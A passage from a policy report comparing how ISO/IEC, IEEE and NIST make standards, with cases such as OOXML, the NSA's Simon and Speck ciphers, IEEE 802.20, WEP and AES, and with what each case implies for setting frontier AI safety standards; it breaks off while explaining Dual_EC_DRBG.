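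Publication, the remedy that worked for ciphers, is harder to apply to AI models. Once a cipher is public, anyone with a computer can attack it for years, and a successful attack shows that it is weak. Publication doesn't guarantee a sound design, as NIST's Dual_EC_DRBG random-number generator showed, but it lets outsiders check. Publishing an AI safety standard would not open the models themselves to the same scrutiny, because developers can keep their strongest models on their own servers. Midnight Blue could buy a radio and take it apart without asking ETSI, but an outside evaluator of an AI model usually needs the developer's permission, and the model may have changed by the time the results are out. Models whose parameters anyone can download are closer to published ciphers.

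AI developers have one advantage over the owners of old radios. A developer that finds a weak safeguard in a model on its own servers can replace the safeguard for every user at once, whereas GEA-1 stayed in handsets for years after the ban. Developers can't do this for downloaded copies of a model, which nobody can recall.

Secrecy is also easier to justify for some AI tests than it was for TEA1. A sound cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret, but publishing an AI test in full can make it useless or even dangerous. A standards body could publish the method and the pass mark and share the questions only with independent evaluators, provided that the developer had to give those evaluators access to the model.

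## ISO/IEC: one vote per country

ISO and IEC give each member country one vote, so China's counts for as much as Malta's, and companies have none. By contrast, votes depend on turnover at ETSI and on population at CEN and CENELEC. ISO and IEC members have a mixed record of resisting pressure. Over about ten years, they approved a document format that Microsoft had lobbied hard for and rejected two ciphers from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

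### Who votes and what a draft needs

ISO and IEC do their joint work on information technology in a committee called JTC 1, and its subcommittee SC 42 writes the AI standards. A national standards body can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which may comment and attend. Every national body may vote on a draft international standard, including observers and those that never joined the committee.

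The rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives. A single edition for both organisations came into force on 5 October 2026, as announced by Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. Under these ISO/IEC rules, a draft has to meet two conditions:

- at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

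Abstentions don't count, and neither does a vote against that comes without technical comments.

SC 42 had 49 participating members and 26 observers in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). If all 75 voted for or against a draft, 17 participating members or any 19 of the 75 could defeat it. Abstentions lower these numbers. If only 24 participating members voted for or against, nine would be enough. A company that wanted to stop a safety requirement would need allies in several national committees, but these could be in small countries, whose votes carry less weight at CEN and CENELEC.

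Before the ballot, the committee has to reach consensus on the text, and its chair decides whether it has. The chair must try to resolve serious objections, but the Directives state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If the chair is unsure, approval by two thirds of the participating members voting is enough. This means no single country, however powerful, can block a clause.

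Some organisations take part without a vote. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and ETUC among those in liaison with SC 42. They can send experts to working groups, comment on drafts and propose new projects.

### Time and money

The votes and consultations on an ordinary standard take 38 weeks: 12 for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and six for the final ballot. They can take 24 weeks if the committee skips the committee draft and the enquiry leads to no technical changes. Starting a project now requires a two-thirds majority, not the simple majority that the AI Standards Hub's guide describes.

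Writing the text takes much longer than voting on it. ISO and IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached the final ballot stage within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year. AI projects tend to need that time. Filip (2024), in *Opening Plenary Report, Versailles, October 2024*, proposed extending one SC 42 project from 24 months to 36 and another, on nudging, from 18 months to 36. Six months earlier, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) had set a 36-month schedule for an amendment to its 2022 framework for machine learning, with publication due in October 2026. If the committee met that date, the update to this basic description of the technology came more than four years after the original.

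Experts join through their national committee. BSI and DIN apply the same terms as for European work, and the US committee, INCITS, charges its member organisations an annual fee. Travel can cost more than the fee. SC 42 holds two plenary meetings a year, recently in Seoul, Versailles, Delhi and Singapore. About half of the roughly 250 participants attend online, which helps smaller organisations.

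ISO/IEC also charges for the finished text, while ETSI publishes its standards for free. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. That is a small expense for a company seeking a certificate, but a journalist or campaigner who wants to check a developer's claims against several standards could easily spend a thousand francs.

### How OOXML became an international standard

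Office Open XML, or OOXML, is the format of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. In the mid-2000s some governments began to favour open standards for their documents, and in 2006 ISO and IEC approved a rival format, OpenDocument. Microsoft took OOXML to Ecma International, an industry standards body in Geneva. Ecma approved it and submitted it to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure, so the roughly 6,000-page text skipped the drafting and committee stages and went straight to a five-month ballot.

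The ballot on OOXML closed on 2 September 2007. It was open to 104 countries, including 41 participating members of JTC 1, according to Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007). Microsoft acknowledged in *Voting on DIS 29500* that OOXML had failed both conditions for approval. Countries could then change their votes, and ISO (2008) announced that OOXML had met both conditions by 29 March 2008.

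| | Condition | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least 66.7% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All votes against | At most 25% | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

In the 2007 ballot, OOXML fell five votes short of the approval it needed among participating members, but exceeded the limit on opposing votes by only one. With margins this small, it mattered which countries had joined. JTC 1 had about 30 participating members earlier in 2007, and about 11 more joined in the months before the ballot closed. Most of these new members voted in favour.

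Companies also joined national committees late. In Sweden, more than 20 firms, most of them Microsoft partners, paid the fee and joined the committee just before its vote, which went in favour of OOXML. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they took part. Microsoft called this one employee's mistake and said it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote, but only because one company had voted more than once; the late recruitment broke none of its rules. By then it was too late to vote again, so Sweden abstained.

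National bodies had sent in about 3,500 comments with their votes. Directions on Microsoft (2007) reported that Microsoft had high hopes for a meeting in February 2008, where countries might drop their objections once Ecma had dealt with them. The delegates had five days. They discussed only a fraction of Ecma's proposed changes and decided most of the rest in a single batch vote. Countries then had 30 days to reconsider their votes. Norway switched to yes although most of its committee was opposed, and 13 committee members later resigned.

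Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The technical boards of ISO and IEC found too little support for the appeals and let publication go ahead, according to ISO.

Microsoft had a reasonable case for the standard itself. Its customers had billions of documents in older Office formats, and a public specification would help other companies' software read them. Microsoft also complained that its rivals, above all IBM, were lobbying against it. The opposition was organised, and EDRi's *OOXML* reports that an online petition against the format collected more than 45,000 signatures. eWeek's *Microsoft Loses, Spins Open XML Vote* shows that Microsoft conceded it had lost the first vote. The company then won the second under the published rules.

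The members rejected the first version, their comments led to changes, and the revised text comfortably passed both conditions, so ISO could correctly add that its procedure had worked. But the conditions depend only on how many countries vote each way, and don't distinguish a country that has studied 6,000 pages from one that joined in August because a supplier asked it to.

The current Directives fix part of this. A committee that wants to adopt an outside document must first approve the idea in a four-week ballot, again by two thirds, before the 12-week enquiry begins. If the comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption ends unless the body that wrote the document agreed in advance to put it through the ordinary process. OOXML, with its 3,500 comments, would almost certainly have fallen under this rule.

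A country can still join a committee or change its status at any time. ISO and IEC demote participating members that fail to vote, but this only catches countries that stop voting after the vote they joined for. Under the Directives, national bodies should take account of all relevant interests at home, but they decide who sits on their own committees. A company could therefore still do what Microsoft's partners did in Sweden unless the country's own rules prevent it.

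### Why Simon and Speck failed

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, ciphers for devices with little computing power, such as sensors and radio tags. According to the NSA, the US national body proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard in the autumn of 2014. Two of the agency's designers became the project's editors, so they were responsible for answering objections to their own ciphers from other countries' experts.

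Germany and Norway objected from the start. The main complaint was that the NSA hadn't published a design rationale, which normally explains what attacks the designers tried and why they think the cipher will resist them. Trust was also low because of the NSA's part in Dual_EC_DRBG, a suspect random-number generator that ISO and IEC had adopted as well.

The NSA produced a rationale in 2017, but it relied mostly on outsiders' research. Both ciphers work in repeated rounds, and the security margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack cannot break. The NSA put the margin at about 30% on average and above 25% in every case. The experts combined the figures in the NSA's own document and found that no version of Speck had a margin above about 18%. The editors replied that the experts had misread the English.

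The editors gave way on other points and removed the versions with the smallest block sizes, which were the most efficient and also the easiest to attack. But they refused to say whether the NSA knew of attacks that academics hadn't found. The agency has said it knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers, and nobody has published a break of the full versions.

The committee voted three times on whether the draft was ready for the enquiry. It needed two thirds of the votes cast.

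| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The draft passed the threshold in the second ballot, and the committee could have treated this as consensus. It sent out another draft instead because the editors still wouldn't answer the experts' questions. After the third ballot, countries meeting in Wuhan in April 2018 voted eight to four, with four abstentions, to cancel the project, and the parent committee confirmed the decision. The working group added that the ciphers had failed to win enough confidence, and that the decision was not a judgment on their security. Much of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from participating experts who were critical of the NSA, so the ballot results are firmer evidence than the accounts of the editors' behavior.

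OOXML and the two ciphers needed the same two-thirds majority, but OOXML skipped the committee stage because it was on the fast track. The NSA first had to persuade a working group of cryptographers, who could keep asking the same question for years, and no deadline would force a decision in the NSA's favour.

Abstentions also helped. In the first ballot on the ciphers, 26 of the 49 national bodies abstained, presumably because many had no cryptographers to advise them. By contrast, only nine of JTC 1's 41 participating members abstained on OOXML. The new Directives encourage national bodies to abstain if they lack expert advice, which is sensible but depends on their restraint. The NSA also had no network of business partners with a reason to join national committees, and few companies' sales depended on the result.

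The case is less reassuring for frontier AI, because eight countries could stop a strict safety test the same way they stopped the ciphers. The procedure favours those who want nothing adopted. In cryptography they are usually the cautious side, because engineers can keep using an older cipher they trust, but if a committee fails to adopt a limit on dangerous AI models, developers carry on without one.

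The refusal also applied to only one committee. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags in November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan meeting. Genorma lists the Simon standard under SC 31, the subcommittee for automatic identification, which confirmed it in 2024. The NSA's ciphers only had to move to another subcommittee of JTC 1, whereas BITS had to go from the IETF to ETSI to get its weaker version of TLS.

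### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 require

SC 42's two best-known standards for managing AI both date from 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on what an AI company should consider at each step of ISO 31000's risk process. It contains no requirements, so nobody can be certified against it.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set an AI policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, audit itself and have its senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns. The company can leave out any control it considers unnecessary if it explains why. In 2025 SC 42 added a standard on impact assessments and another for the auditors who certify companies.

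This flexibility helps explain why the European Commission found 42001 unsuitable for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. That system is meant to ensure that each product complies with the Act, while a system under 42001 serves objectives the company sets for itself.

The two texts also define risk differently. ISO's risk standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which could mean a lost customer or a late product. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A bank could therefore run an excellent 42001 system that concentrates on lawsuits and bad publicity, and still give too little attention to applicants whom its software wrongly refuses a loan. 42001 would require the bank to assess the software's impact on those applicants, but the bank would decide how much impact was acceptable, whereas the Act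 doesn't let a provider choose which of its duties apply. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 to fill this gap.

The same objection would apply to a frontier safety law that relied on 42001, because the company would still decide how much risk to accept and the public would bear most of it. The ISO/IEC Directives call for performance requirements "whenever possible", but SC 42 hasn't yet written one that defines when a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

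### Who leads SC 42

SC 42 is growing quickly. In October 2023 it had 37 participating members and 20 published documents (Diab, 2023, *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*). Two years later it had 49 members, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects.

The United States holds the main leadership posts. Its national body, ANSI, provides the secretariat, and the US nominee, Wael Diab, is chair until the end of 2027. The chair has no vote and must set aside any national position, but he decides whether the members have reached consensus and whether an objection is serious enough to hold up a draft. That discretion could matter a great deal in a dispute over frontier models, most of which come from American companies.

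China has concentrated on leading projects, which lets it run the drafting and often supply the first text. Its market regulator said in November 2026 that the country was leading 29 basic AI standards in ISO and IEC and promoting another 49 for particular industries (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). The regulator said it had organised major companies and research institutes to do the work. But as the NSA found, leading a project doesn't guarantee that other countries will vote for the standard, and China has only one vote.

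The Chinese figures measure effort more than results. An official from a Chinese standards institute also said that EU bodies had adopted one of the Chinese-led standards, on data quality, as an important reference for assessing AI compliance. But following that standard doesn't give a presumption of conformity, because it isn't a harmonised standard.

Companies have no vote in SC 42, but they employ many of the experts. Formally, these experts act in a personal capacity and don't represent the country that appointed them. ISO doesn't publish a list of their employers, so industry's share is no easier for outsiders to measure than in JTC 21. The leading AI developers may even have too few people in SC 42, since OpenAI reportedly doesn't take part in formal standards work.

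### Frontier models

SC 42 doesn't appear to have started a project specifically on frontier models. Its 2025 business plan mentions artificial general intelligence only as a "potential" topic for one working group in five years or more. Several projects cover related subjects, but none sets a limit on what a model may do.

New work on reporting AI incidents could fill one gap in the existing risk standards. Another project deals with the risks of generative AI. According to a proposal on that subject, which India's standards body, BIS, has put online, no standard defines who is responsible for which risks, and existing standards, including ISO/IEC 23894, leave gaps. The division of responsibility matters for frontier models because one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public.

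Singapore is promoting a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would make test results easier to reproduce and compare. SC 42 considered it at its April 2026 meeting, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). A pass mark is useless if two laboratories get different results from the same model, so a common test method would be progress, though it wouldn't determine who sets the pass mark.

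A proposed standard for evaluating large language models excludes proprietary ones, so it wouldn't apply to the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models*, from Serbia's standards body, ISS, records that the ballot on starting the project closed on 9 December 2025. By late January, ISS listed the project as only a preliminary item, which suggests that it didn't win approval. ISO and IEC drop a preliminary item that doesn't become a formal proposal within 24 months.

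Governments with the relevant expertise aren't rushing to use SC 42 either. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argued in 2024 that AI safety institutes were well placed to help, because they combine technical knowledge with a government's ability to bring people together. But in October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute set out plans to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). A single government institute also can't join SC 42 as a liaison organisation, since these must be multinational, so it has to send its experts through its national body.

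The most direct work on frontier risks is American. In June 2026, INCITS invited people to help write a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI, including cybersecurity and biological threats, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports the project. The framework is a national standard, but INCITS also runs the US committee that takes part in SC 42, so it would be well placed to propose the text there.

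ISO/IEC could adopt an existing document quickly through the procedure that replaced the fast track used for OOXML. Any participating member can propose the document, and the two votes take 16 weeks, compared with the three years that SC 42 often needs. An industry consortium can use the same procedure, but two thirds of the participating members that vote must first recognise it as a submitter, which adds eight weeks. This is probably the only ISO/IEC procedure fast enough to keep up with frontier AI.

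It would also leave national bodies to accept or reject a finished text written partly by the companies it covers. Most of those bodies represent countries with no frontier developer and few people who can judge a test for dangerous capabilities. If they abstained, as many did on the ciphers, a small group of countries would decide, and they might decide well if they had the right experts. If they voted anyway, the result could depend on who had lobbied them, as it did with OOXML.

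## IEEE: votes by individuals or by companies

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a US-based professional association best known for its Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards. Engineers or organisations vote directly, rather than through national committees that a company could pack, as happened at ISO. Each has one vote regardless of size. Voting costs little, which makes it easy for a small charity to take part but also for a large company to bring in many of its own people to vote.

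### Two kinds of project

When IEEE's standards arm, IEEE SA, authorises a project, it decides whether individuals or "entities", meaning organisations, will vote on the result.

| | Individual project | Entity project |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | People, on their own judgement | Organisations, through a representative |
| Fee to join the working group | None for ordinary members | Entity membership |
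| Yearly fee to vote in final ballots | $68 for IEEE members, $306 for others | $4,200 to $16,000 |
| Votes | One per person | One per organisation |
| Smallest final ballot group | 10 people | 5 organisations |

The *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* lists the lowest entity fee for universities, charities and government agencies, and the highest for companies with revenue above $500 million. A charity pays more than it would at ETSI, but its vote at IEEE counts as much as Google's.

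Individual votes are much cheaper than entity votes. A large company pays $16,000 for one entity vote, enough to cover the yearly dues of 52 people who aren't IEEE members. Individuals are supposed to act on their own qualifications and experience, but many have employers that pay for their time and travel.

A company can also pay for access, though not for extra votes. The "elite" tier of IEEE SA's *Corporate Alliance* costs $150,000 a year, and the programme includes meetings where members give "input and direction" on IEEE's standards activities.

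### What a ballot needs

A working group writes the draft, and a separate ballot group then votes on it. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sets these conditions:

- at least 75% of the ballot group return a vote;
- fewer than 30% of the returned votes are abstentions;
- at least 75% of those who vote for or against are in favour, ignoring votes against that come without comments;
- no interest category, such as producers or users, makes up more than a third of the group.

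The last rule prevents producers from passing a standard alone, but they can still block one. Suppose 15 organisations vote on a safety test for frontier models: five developers, five companies that use their models, and five universities and charities. The developers are exactly at the limit. If they all vote against the test and everyone else votes for it, the test gets 67% of the vote and fails. Supporters would need at least 15 votes to overcome the developers' five, so they would have to recruit five more organisations before the ballot began. At the lowest entity fee, that would cost $21,000 a year.

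IEEE also prohibits "dominance", which IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* define to include both pushing a text through unfairly and using excessive influence to delay one. If the Standards Board finds dominance, the default remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with the dominant party as one vote.

Enforcing this rule depends on knowing who pays each participant. Participants must disclose their employer and anyone else who has sponsored their participation, even if a contract forbids it. The minutes of each meeting must list the participants with their affiliations. The European Commission told the EU's ombudsman that it doesn't have this information for JTC 21.

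A project has four years before it needs an extension. The last steps take at least about four months, because the invitation to join the ballot group stays open for at least 15 days, the public can comment for 60 days, and the finished text must reach the Standards Board at least 40 days before one of its quarterly meetings. Members of the public have to buy the draft to read it. They can appeal a breach of procedure but not a technical decision, so a consumer group couldn't appeal on the ground that a test was too easy.

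### How IEEE suspended 802.20

The dominance rule had its hardest test in 802.20, a project IEEE authorised in December 2002 to develop a mobile broadband standard that would work in vehicles travelling at up to 250 km/h. By 2005 Qualcomm was promoting its own technology for the standard, while Intel and Motorola backed mobile WiMAX, a competing IEEE standard.

In January 2006 an Intel engineer alleged that 20 or more consultants appeared to be voting as a bloc in the IEEE's 802.20 group, according to Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale* (2006). That month the group narrowed its choice to a joint proposal from Qualcomm and Kyocera. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* estimated that Qualcomm held two thirds to three quarters of the group's votes. In June the group's chair, Jerry Upton, disclosed that he was a consultant for Qualcomm.

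Other IEEE engineers had already stopped trusting the group's majority. In March 2006 the group voted 51 to 8 to extend its project (IEEE 802, *802 EC PAR Extension Vote*, 2006), but the committee that supervises all 802 projects refused the extension by 8 votes to 6.

IEEE's Standards Board suspended the 802.20 group on 8 June. The board's chair cited unusually bitter disputes and a preliminary investigation that had found "a lack of transparency, possible 'dominance', and other irregularities" (Mills, 2006, *Status of 802.20*). A month earlier, IEEE had said more bluntly that it was concerned that members' disclosures were "materially incomplete" and that the group "has become dominated", according to the memo quoted in *Update on IEEE 802.20* (Mills, 2006). Neither document names a company.

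In September the board replaced all the group's officers, dissolved its ballot groups and required everyone to declare who was paying for them (TMCnet, 2006). The resulting public list, IEEE 802's *802.20 Declarations of Affiliation*, names nearly 200 people. Ten of them, including Upton, worked for themselves or for other firms but gave Qualcomm as an affiliation. Another 23 worked for Qualcomm or its subsidiary Flarion. Together they made up about a sixth of the list, far below the share of votes that the trade press had estimated. However, the list covers everyone who filed a declaration after the suspension, not those who could vote before it.

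Qualcomm wasn't the only company with consultants in the group. *Critical Failures the IEEE 802.20 Technology Selection Process Document* (Jette, Oprescu-Surcobe and colleagues, 2006) criticised the way the group had chosen its technology. It was written by four engineers, three of them Motorola employees. The fourth ran his own consultancy and declared Motorola as his affiliation. The complaints also suited Intel and Motorola commercially, since every month of delay helped WiMAX. IEEE had to consider both that the complaints might be commercially motivated and that they might be right about the votes.

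### The new voting rule and the fate of the standard

Concerns about dominance continued under new officers. In July 2007 the 802 committee members without a conflict of interest gave each organisation in the group a single vote. The group then voted unanimously to send its draft to a ballot, according to Microwave Journal's *IEEE Modifies Balloting Procedures in IEEE 802.20*.

For the final ballot, individuals still voted, but an oversight committee grouped them into blocs by affiliation and counted one vote per bloc. Under IEEE 802's *802.20 Sponsor Ballot Procedure*, a single vote against with a comment made the whole bloc's vote a no, even if everyone else in it was in favour. IEEE 802's *Recirculation Results* (2008) gives the following results for one round in early 2008.

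| | Counted by bloc | Counted by individual |
|---|---|---|
| Size of ballot group | 70 | 153 |
| Return rate | 92.8% | 84.3% |
| Approval | 75.9% | 77.3% |

The draft had 44 blocs in favour and 14 against. If one of the 44 had switched sides, approval would have dropped to 74%, below the threshold. But the two methods gave nearly the same result, which suggests the standard had broad support by then and no longer relied on one company's votes.

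An unfortunate side effect of the blocs was that more than 30 consultants, independent engineers and others had to share one vote, while Intel and Qualcomm had one each. A similar rule in an AI project could leave independent safety researchers with a single vote between them.

IEEE approved the standard in June 2008, two years after the suspension and five and a half years after the project began. By March 2011 the group had only five voting members, and Klerer proposed putting the group into hibernation (*10-day EC Email Ballot +++ Hibernation of 802.20*, 2011). IEEE withdrew the standard in May 2018 (IEEE SA, *IEEE 802.20-2008*, 2008). Mobile operators had mostly chosen 3GPP's LTE over 802.20 and WiMAX.

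IEEE therefore fixed its procedure, but too slowly to help the standard succeed in the market. It still did more than ISO and IEC, which let the OOXML result stand.

The dominance rule would be less useful against several frontier developers that want the same thing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are separate organisations, so each would have its own vote in an entity ballot. IEEE could limit their influence by treating them as one interest category, but they could still block a text together, as in the example above.

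### Why Wi-Fi encryption failed

IEEE's Wi-Fi group made a different kind of mistake with WEP, the encryption in the first Wi-Fi standard. IEEE approved that standard in 1997 and kept WEP in the 1999 edition, as Wi-Fi was reaching ordinary buyers.

WEP used a cipher called RC4, which turns a key into a long stream of apparently random bits and combines them with the message. The same stream must never protect two messages, because an eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted messages can cancel it out and often work out both. WEP tried to prevent this by adding a fresh 24-bit number to the key for each packet of data. But there are only 2^24, or about 16.8 million, such numbers. A busy network sending 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits per second would use them all in about five hours:

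(1,500 × 8 ÷ 11,000,000) × 2^24 ≈ 18,300 seconds

After that the streams had to repeat, and most networks kept the same key for months. WEP's check for tampering was also too simple, so an attacker could change a message and update the check to match without knowing the key.

Jesse Walker, an Intel engineer, warned the IEEE group in October 2000 that a longer key wouldn't make WEP secure. Early in 2001 Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner published practical attacks on it. That August, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that the way WEP used RC4 let an attacker recover the key, and free software that did this soon followed.

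IEEE approved the replacement, 802.11i, in June 2004, nearly four years after Walker's warning. The group wanted an interim fix that would run on equipment people already owned, and it had to drop its first choice of method for the new AES cipher because of patent claims. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry association that certifies products, took the interim fix from the unfinished draft and began certifying products with it in 2003, under the name WPA. The alliance did not make the full replacement compulsory for newly certified products until 2006.

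Export rules partly explain WEP's weakness. US restrictions in the 1990s favoured 40-bit keys, which the original standard used. But manufacturers later sold versions with 104-bit keys, and these were insecure too. WEP also differed from TEA1 in that its designers didn't hide the key's real length.

The voting rules don't seem to have been at fault either, since there is no well-known case of a majority overruling cryptographers who objected to WEP. More likely, too few cryptographers took part. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner argued that inviting experts to review the design would have caught the flaws. IEEE's meetings were open, but the group could have met the 75% threshold with engineers who knew a great deal about radio and little about encryption.

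This is a real risk for frontier AI, because IEEE's rules balance interests but not expertise. A ballot group could have the right mix of producers, users and academics without including anyone who has tested a model for biological risks.

### China and WAPI

In 2003 China announced that Wi-Fi equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, its own encryption standard. WAPI's cipher was secret, and foreign manufacturers would have had to work with designated Chinese companies to use it. The US government protested, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

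China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC, where it competed with 802.11i. In 2006 the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China accused IEEE of unfair conduct and appealed, without success. But from 2009, Chinese regulators allowed phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, so manufacturers put both in the phones they sold in China.

A large country can therefore reject IEEE's standard at home even if other countries don't do the same. China had a strong reason to accept the 802.11i Wi-Fi standard alongside its own, because Chinese phones have to work on foreign networks. A country that ignores an AI safety standard doesn't lose compatibility in this way, so its developers would be at a disadvantage only if foreign laws or customers required the standard.

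### IEEE's standards for AI

IEEE started work on AI early. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2023 that IEEE's AI standards partly competed with those of ISO and IEC, and that IEEE was moving faster in some areas. IEEE's main contribution is the 7000 series on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems.

IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes how to consider ethical values when designing a system. The developer identifies the people a product will affect, asks which values matter to them, ranks those values and turns them into design requirements that it can trace through the project. A hospital that wanted an AI triage tool might find that patients cared about being able to reach a nurse, and then require a button for that. But the standard only prescribes a process. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the tool, and the developer decides which values prevail.

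Other standards in the series cover subjects such as privacy, bias and systems that need to fail safely. IEEE 7001, on transparency, comes closest to a measurable standard. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, accident investigators and safety certifiers. For users, a low level might require a clear manual, while a higher one requires the system to explain, when asked, what it has just done. An assessor can check which level a product reaches.

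That scale would be a useful template for a frontier standard, because a regulator or buyer could specify the level it wants. But IEEE 7001 mostly leaves the choice of level to them and the developer. It also measures only transparency, and a model could explain its reasoning very well while helping someone make a weapon.

IEEE offers many of the standards in its 7000 series for free. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard in 2022. IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, an AI ethics certification scheme with its own criteria, and the city of Vienna was among its first users. None of this gives a company a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, since IEEE can't write harmonised standards.

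IEEE has also authorised projects closer to frontier safety, including P3395 on safeguards and controls for AI models, P3396 on evaluating AI risk and safety, and P7018 on the security and trustworthiness of generative pretrained models. These could become useful, but authorisation only lets a working group start writing. No standard in the 7000 series sets a limit on dangerous capabilities or specifies when a developer must withhold a model.

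If one of these groups did agree on a test, it could publish it as a "trial-use" standard, which expires after three years. IEEE SA recommends trial-use standards for technologies so new that the concepts are still developing. The text has to pass the same ballot as any other standard, so the developers could still block it. But a temporary pass mark might be easier to get through, and the expiry date would force IEEE to replace it or let it lapse. However, IEEE can't amend a trial-use standard before it expires, except to correct errors.

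## NIST's record in cryptography: AES and Dual_EC_DRBG

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency whose staff decide what goes into its cryptographic standards after hearing from anyone who wants to comment. The process has no members, fees or ballots. Within ten years it produced both AES, probably the most trusted cipher in the world, and Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that very likely gave the NSA a way to read encrypted traffic.

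### How NIST decides

A 2002 law makes NIST responsible for the security standards of federal computer systems, except national security systems, according to a 2014 NIST press release. Only federal agencies must follow the standards, but companies that sell to the government usually build them into their products, so the standards spread well beyond the government.

NIST normally publishes a draft, takes comments for 30 to 90 days and revises the text. Commenting is free, but neither a large company nor a graduate student gets a vote on the result. The Secretary of Commerce approves the most formal standards.

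The quality of a standard therefore depends heavily on NIST's judgement. The law also requires NIST to consult the NSA, which employs far more cryptographers. The NSA helps protect American communications, but it also intercepts foreign ones, and a weak standard makes interception easier.

The NSA's advice both strengthened and weakened NIST's first cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977. DES came from an IBM design with a 128-bit key, but the final version had a 56-bit key and unexplained internal changes. Cryptographers were suspicious of both. Years later they discovered that the internal changes protected DES against an attack that had not been publicly known. But the short key, which the NSA had argued for, was a weakness, and by the mid-1990s an attacker with enough money could try every possible key.

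### The AES competition

NIST needed a replacement for DES that people would trust, so it held an open competition. According to its *AES Overview*, NIST announced the project on 2 January 1997, took comments, and issued the formal call for ciphers that September. Entries had to be unclassified, public, and able to work with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. The winner had to be free for anyone to use. NIST published its criteria before it saw the entries. Security came first, followed by cost (including speed and memory) and practical features such as flexibility.

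| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1997 | Formal call for ciphers |
| August 1998 | NIST accepts 15 candidates; first conference, in California |
| March 1999 | Second conference, in Rome |
| August 1999 | NIST names five finalists |
| April 2000 | Third conference, in New York |
| October 2000 | NIST chooses Rijndael |
| November 2001 | NIST publishes the standard |

Between conferences, the competitors tried to break each other's ciphers. Finding a flaw in a rival's design improved a team's own chances and gave it a result to publish. Cryptographers in the audience broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it, while other entries took longer to break.

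The finalists were MARS from IBM, RC6 from the security company RSA, Serpent, Twofish and Rijndael. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) explains that NIST chose them after a first round of research and then relied on further public analysis to pick the winner. Nobody found a practical attack on any of the five, so NIST could give weight to how well each ran on devices from smart cards to servers. The NSA studied their performance in hardware, and NIST published the study five months before its decision.

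Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed Rijndael. In an informal poll at the New York conference, 86 people had favoured it and 10 had opposed it, the best result of the five finalists. The poll didn't bind NIST, but it meant that NIST's choice of Rijndael surprised few of the people best able to criticise it.

The losing teams had good reasons to accept the result. They had known the criteria from the start, had spent two years attacking Rijndael without success, and could read NIST's reasons in a long report. NIST, a US agency, was also hard to accuse of favouritism because it had chosen a design by two Europeans over entries from IBM and RSA. Bruce Schneier, whose team had designed Twofish, publicly praised the process. Some cryptographers still preferred Serpent, which was slower but had a larger safety margin, though they could explain NIST's choice by how it weighed speed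 against caution, without suspecting a hidden motive.

AES has lasted well. The NSA approved it for classified information in 2003, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a better attack on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling, but the attack doesn't affect any system in use. This confidence took time to build, since the competition lasted almost five years.

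### How the constants could give away the output

Computers get their secret keys from a random-number generator, so anyone who can predict its output can usually work out the keys, however good the cipher is. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two constants, P and Q, which are published in the standard, and a secret number called its state. At each step it multiplies the state by Q to get its output, and by P to get its next state.

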